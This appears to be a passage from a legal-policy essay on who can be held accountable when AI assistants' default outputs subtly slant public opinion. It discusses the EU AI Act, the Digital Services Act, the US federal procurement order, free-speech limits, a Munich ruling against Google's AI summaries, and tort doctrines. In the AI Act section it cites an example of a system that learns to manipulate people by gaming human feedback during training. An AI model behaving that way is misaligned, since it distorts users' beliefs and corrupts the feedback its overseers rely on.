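People may even assign blame more readily than credit. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. In the version where the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. In the version where it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally, and people praised him far less than they blamed him in the first version. A developer that pays no attention to its effect on public opinion is in a similar position. It has earned little credit for a good effect, and its indifference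 is part of the complaint about a bad one.

Nor can a developer excuse a model's bad effects by pointing to its good ones. A hospital that saves a thousand lives a year still has to explain why it operated on the wrong knee. Offsetting would make more sense if any attempt to remove a slant also made the model worse at correcting false beliefs. There may be cases like that. For example, when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased, fewer of them gave up a mistaken belief about economics. A developer that faced such a trade-off could fairly defend the less harmful option if it explained the choice. For the strike summaries, it would have to show that the trade-off exists, and the recall results from Yale suggest that it doesn't.

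## Whom existing law holds to account

A developer that can't point to such a trade-off has a poor excuse for slanted strike summaries, but it may not be breaking any law. Lawmakers wrote the relevant rules mostly to deal with liars, fraudsters and propagandists. The student's summary contains no false sentence, and nobody set out to influence her. A law can apply to opinion drift only if it covers unintended effects.

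The European Union has the most rules that might hold someone to account when the default outputs of AI assistants shift public opinion. Its AI Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI model or system on the market under its own name. The term covers developers and usually also companies that build products on their models, such as the maker of a homework app. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a school. People who use AI only in their private lives have no deployer's duties, so a student who uses the homework app has none. A teacher who uses a chatbot to prepare lessons is acting professionally, and her school could have duties.

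### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. Because the ban includes the word "effect", it seems well suited to unintended shifts in opinion. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

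The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the article into four conditions, all of which must be met. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expects courts and regulators to give them weight (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025).

| Condition | Does drift from default outputs meet it? |
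| --- | --- |
| Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful |
| The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Rarely |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost never |

On technique, the guidelines are broader than the word "purposefully" suggests, because they cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses this point. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that learns to manipulate because it can "game" human feedback during training. Their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A summary that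 dwells on the strikers' kitchens and omits the strike's failure is somewhat like misdirection.

But the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took suitable precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. This condition is close to the ordinary test for negligence. A developer that tested its model for slant but failed to detect it would probably fall under the exclusion.

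The condition about decisions is harder to meet. The Commission accepts that impaired decision-making can include the way people form opinions and beliefs. It also borrows from consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so it is no defence that every sentence was true. But the influence must be substantial, and the person must decide something differently as a result. A student who feels slightly warmer towards the strikers hasn't decided anything, and while a voter might decide differently, few votes would change.

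The harm requirement is the biggest obstacle to applying the ban. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention harm to society mainly as something that can make these worse. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the effect on individuals must still be "material and significant in each case". A drift in public opinion has a tiny effect on each person, though the total may be large. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because it carries the highest fines.

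### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act also deals with risks to society directly. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty falls on the developer alone and doesn't depend on intent.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act covers slanted outputs, because they take the term to mean illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation that spreads widely. Article 3(65) defines the term more broadly, by its impact, including reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The kinds of content they list come from Recital 110 in the Act's explanatory preamble, and that recital also mentions harmful bias and threats to democratic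 values.

A bigger problem is that the definition requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is good evidence that slant is not, because most of the models that shifted people's posts were small. The Commission could reply that popular models do more damage because of their reach, which the definition also mentions. But a court might not accept this, because a model can be popular without being especially capable.

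The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, including "harmful manipulation". It defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

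Unlike the ban in Article 5, this definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour, with particular emphasis on influence that people can't reasonably detect. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a plan. The definition suits stealth persuasion and would cover a model that propagandists could easily use, but it is a poor fit for an accidental preference for one opening sentence. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the named four, including risks to democratic processes. A developer could list opinion drift among these, though the Code doesn't clearly require it.

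The Act's entry on elections helps even less. Annex III classes as "high-risk" any system "intended to be used for influencing" an election or people's voting behaviour, and the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that influencing votes isn't the stated goal of the models and features they studied, but suggest that the Act might apply if research showed that these tools do influence voters. That seems wrong for this entry, because proof that a general chatbot had swung an election wouldn't change what its provider had said it was for.

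The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of it as not yet in force is out of date. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore ask OpenAI whether its assessment of systemic risks considered slant in default outputs and, if not, why.

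### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their design, functioning and use, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". These services must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

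*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reported that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules on 31 August 2026. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties don't apply to ChatGPT yet. They already apply to Google Search, including its AI summaries, and to X, whose "Explain this post" button favoured pro-life claims.

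It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold, but that many conversations involve no search. If ChatGPT looks up the Seattle strike on the web, the student's answer clearly comes from the search engine, but an answer from its training alone might fall outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That seems the better reading, because the same model writes both answers and the student may not notice which kind she got.

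For research on drift, access to data could matter more than the risk assessment. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, is already using the approved-researcher procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers might similarly request data from OpenAI on which sources its answers on labour disputes rely on. Private conversations aren't publicly accessible, so researchers would need approval and strong safeguards to request them.

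### How wide the accountability gap is

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that these laws leave a "severe accountability gap", because a model that slants people's opinions, "while problematic, is still legal". They think the DSA fails for much the same reason as the AI Act, because slanted outputs don't seem to amount to disinformation or a violation of human rights. They add that nobody has yet shown that such outputs harm civic discourse.

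The gap looks narrower under the DSA. Article 34 covers a statement's effect on civic discourse whether or not the statement is false. It includes foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a company can't wait for proof of harm before it assesses the risk. Several experiments show that default outputs or similar text can move opinion, so a very large service would struggle to argue that the risk isn't worth assessing.

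But they are right that no EU rule forbids the slant itself. A company could write in its risk assessment that its history summaries slightly favour strikers, explain why it considers the effect small, and leave them unchanged. The Commission could challenge that only by arguing that the slant harms civic discourse, and that argument depends on the same disputed standards of truth, autonomy and diversity as any other claim that drift is a harm. These laws therefore create answerability and some forward-looking duties, but not much liability.

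Enforcement may also be weak. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, platforms have dropped a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would help researchers get data, and Google and Microsoft have refused to follow the EU's fact-checking rules. The Commission does sometimes act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly over researchers' access to data, though none of the breaches concerned the slant of Grok's answers.

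### Neutrality for federal buyers

The United States has no general law on slant in AI, but the federal government sets conditions on the AI it buys. The July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

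The word "intentionally" excludes most latent bias from the neutrality principle. The truth-seeking principle has no such limit, so a federal history office might complain that a summary of a strike wasn't objective even if nobody intended the slant. The order doesn't set a measure of objectivity, and its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. An official might therefore treat the sympathetic opening as a breach but accept an equally one-sided opening about the mayor.

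In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask vendors for a way to report outputs that break the principles and for basic documents about the model, including a summary of its training, risks and limitations. If they need more information, they can ask about system prompts, tests for bias and changes that other companies have made to the model. Under the order, a vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

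The duty falls on the vendor, which may be the developer or a company that resells a product built on someone else's model. Only the government, as the customer, can enforce it. The student's chatbot isn't a federal purchase, so she benefits only if the developer provides everyone with the same corrected model.

### How far free speech lets a law go

A government has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in regulating what others may say. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority reasoned that a state can't force social media platforms to change how they select and present posts just because it wants a better political balance. A law requiring every chatbot to give balanced accounts of strikes would face the same objection.

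To claim First Amendment protection, a developer would first have to show that its model's answers are its own speech. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's outputs when it was sued over a teenager's suicide. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument on the ground that chatbots don't produce speech. But in the May 2025 ruling, the judge wrote only that she was "not prepared" to treat the outputs as speech at that stage of the case, which left the question open.

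According to Boyd, companies tend to describe a chatbot's output as their own speech when they want free-speech rights, and as other people's content when they want to avoid blame. Opinion drift makes it hard to maintain both positions. A developer that defended its strike summaries as protected expression would be accepting their slant as its own choice, and could no longer use the excuse that nobody chose it. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform keeps its full free-speech protection if it hands choices about content to an AI tool. An unintended slant may therefore be easier to regulate than a deliberate one.

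Disclosure rules are usually safer than rules about content, but they can also fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced platforms to take positions on disputed questions. A law that made developers publish an official "slant score" might fail for the same reason. A requirement to publish the tests they ran and the results would be easier to defend.

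Regulators can also act against companies that mislead their customers. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral but had never checked, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive without deciding what neutrality requires. Such enforcement reaches only companies that make these claims, so it gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Google's argument that users should double-check

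A German court has ruled on whether users can be left to check AI answers for themselves. Two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's search box suggested searching for their shop's name together with the German word for "scam", and that the resulting AI summary began by confirming the suspicion. The summary accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked them to unrelated companies. It cited a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

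On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop making most of these statements (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. The court replied that the summary used its own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It held Google responsible for these claims because Google offered the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms.

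Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The summary made a complete statement and didn't indicate that it might be unreliable. The court added that these summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

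According to Boyd, Google's results carried a notice by July telling users to double-check AI responses. Such a notice weakens the point about missing hints, but it doesn't change the rule that a speaker isn't excused just because readers can check what was said.

The ruling came in proceedings for a temporary order, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are moving in the same direction on different legal grounds. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry much more weight.

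Two features of the judgment favour people who want companies to answer for default outputs. The claim was for an order to stop, which doesn't require the company to be at fault, so it doesn't matter that nobody at Google meant to defame the publishers. The court also gave Google's free-speech interest less weight than a person's, because the opinion came from an algorithm rather than from anyone at Google. The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on free-speech protection, so Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that such statements have none.

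Other parts of the judgment show why the same legal claim would fail for the strike summary. The publishers could sue because the AI had named them. They won only on statements that the court treated as false, or as opinions without a true basis. They lost over the suggestion that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, because neither summary said so and the court saw it as at most a conclusion readers might draw for themselves. German courts forbid an implied statement only if it is a statement of fact and the text leaves readers no other conclusion. Sympathy for the Seattle strikers meets neither condition, because it is an opinion and the student was free not to form it.

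### Why private lawsuits fit drift badly

A lawsuit over drift would need a plaintiff, but most of the people whose opinions moved don't know it, and many would be content with their new views. If the summary had libelled Seattle's mayor, the student could not have sued, because the damage would have been to the mayor's reputation, and the mayor could not have sued because he died in 1940.

The claimant would also need an injury that the law recognises. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that thousands of people wrongly flagged as possible terrorists in their credit files couldn't sue for damages in federal court because the company had never sent the files to anyone. A slightly changed opinion about a strike is an even less tangible injury. Even bodily harm caused by a book isn't always enough. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants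 after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the contents.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a change of opinion.

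Proof of cause would be the next problem. Suppose again that slanted summaries raise each reader's chance of supporting a new law on strikes from 50% to 50.1%. For a reader who now supports the law, the chance that the slant is the reason is

0.1 ÷ 50.1 ≈ 0.2%.

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a chance above 50%. An assistant's slanted answers would meet that standard only if they more than doubled support for a position, for example from 20% to over 40%. They could therefore add 50,000 supporters among 50 million readers without any one supporter being able to show that the answers had persuaded her.

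A losing candidate would make a better claimant, because she can be identified and has lost something definite. She would still have to show that, measured against a baseline the court accepted, the slant moved more votes than her margin of defeat. She would also have to explain why a chatbot's unintended emphasis is unlawful when a newspaper may openly endorse her opponent.

### Whether market-share liability could help

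Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Many companies had made DES from the same formula, and she couldn't identify which company had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

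Applied to chatbots, this would divide the damages among companies according to use. Pew's figures for the share of people who had used each assistant add up to 116 percentage points. ChatGPT accounts for 44 of those points, so OpenAI would pay about 38% of the damages. Anthropic, with 6 points, would pay about 5%.

Market-share liability wouldn't help someone complaining about drift. Sindell had a recognised injury and a strong case that DES could cause it, and lacked only the name of the manufacturer. Someone complaining about drift may know exactly which company's assistant she used, because her chat history records it, but she lacks a recognised injury and proof that the assistant caused it.

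The rule also works best when the products are equally dangerous, as pills with the same formula are. Chatbots differ in how slanted their answers are, and the slant varies by topic. A company that had carefully removed the slant from its model would pay as much as an equally popular competitor that had never looked for one. *Sindell* eases only one obstacle to tracing drift, which is that several assistants may have contributed to the same shift.

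Market shares might be more useful for dividing up forward-looking duties. If a government charged developers $10 million a year for independent tests of default outputs, OpenAI would owe about $3.8 million and Anthropic about $0.5 million, based on the Pew figures. The government could charge this levy without identifying a victim or proving damage. The levy would give developers more reason to improve if those with less slanted models paid less.

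### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who later worked with Tsirtsis on the audit of X, made a more ambitious proposal in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. They expect such answers to gradually degrade knowledge and make it more uniform, so their proposal addresses something very close to opinion drift, including convergence.

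"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds that EU law contains only limited duties of this kind, which apply to particular sectors. It proposes a new duty for the companies that provide language models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. It also draws on a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box. A Munich court has since gone further by treating a whole AI answer as Google's own statement.

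The duty would fall on the party with the most control, and a regulator could enforce it without finding a victim. The duty would work well for plain errors. If a chatbot kept wrongly telling students that the Seattle strike had won higher pay, the developer would have to correct the error.

Emphasis is harder, because facts alone don't determine how a summary should open. Wachter and colleagues want developers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, which is better than leaving it to the companies. But a majority can be wrong about history, and a government that supervised the process might steer it. In the United States, free-speech law would probably rule out a general duty to align models with the truth, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that even deliberate lies don't lose protection merely because they are false.

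A narrower duty of care might avoid some of these problems. Courts already decide whether doctors and engineers met the standards of their professions, and they could similarly ask whether a summary left out something any competent historian would have included. Leaving out that the strikers went back to work without gaining anything might fail that test, but opening with either their pay or the mayor would pass.
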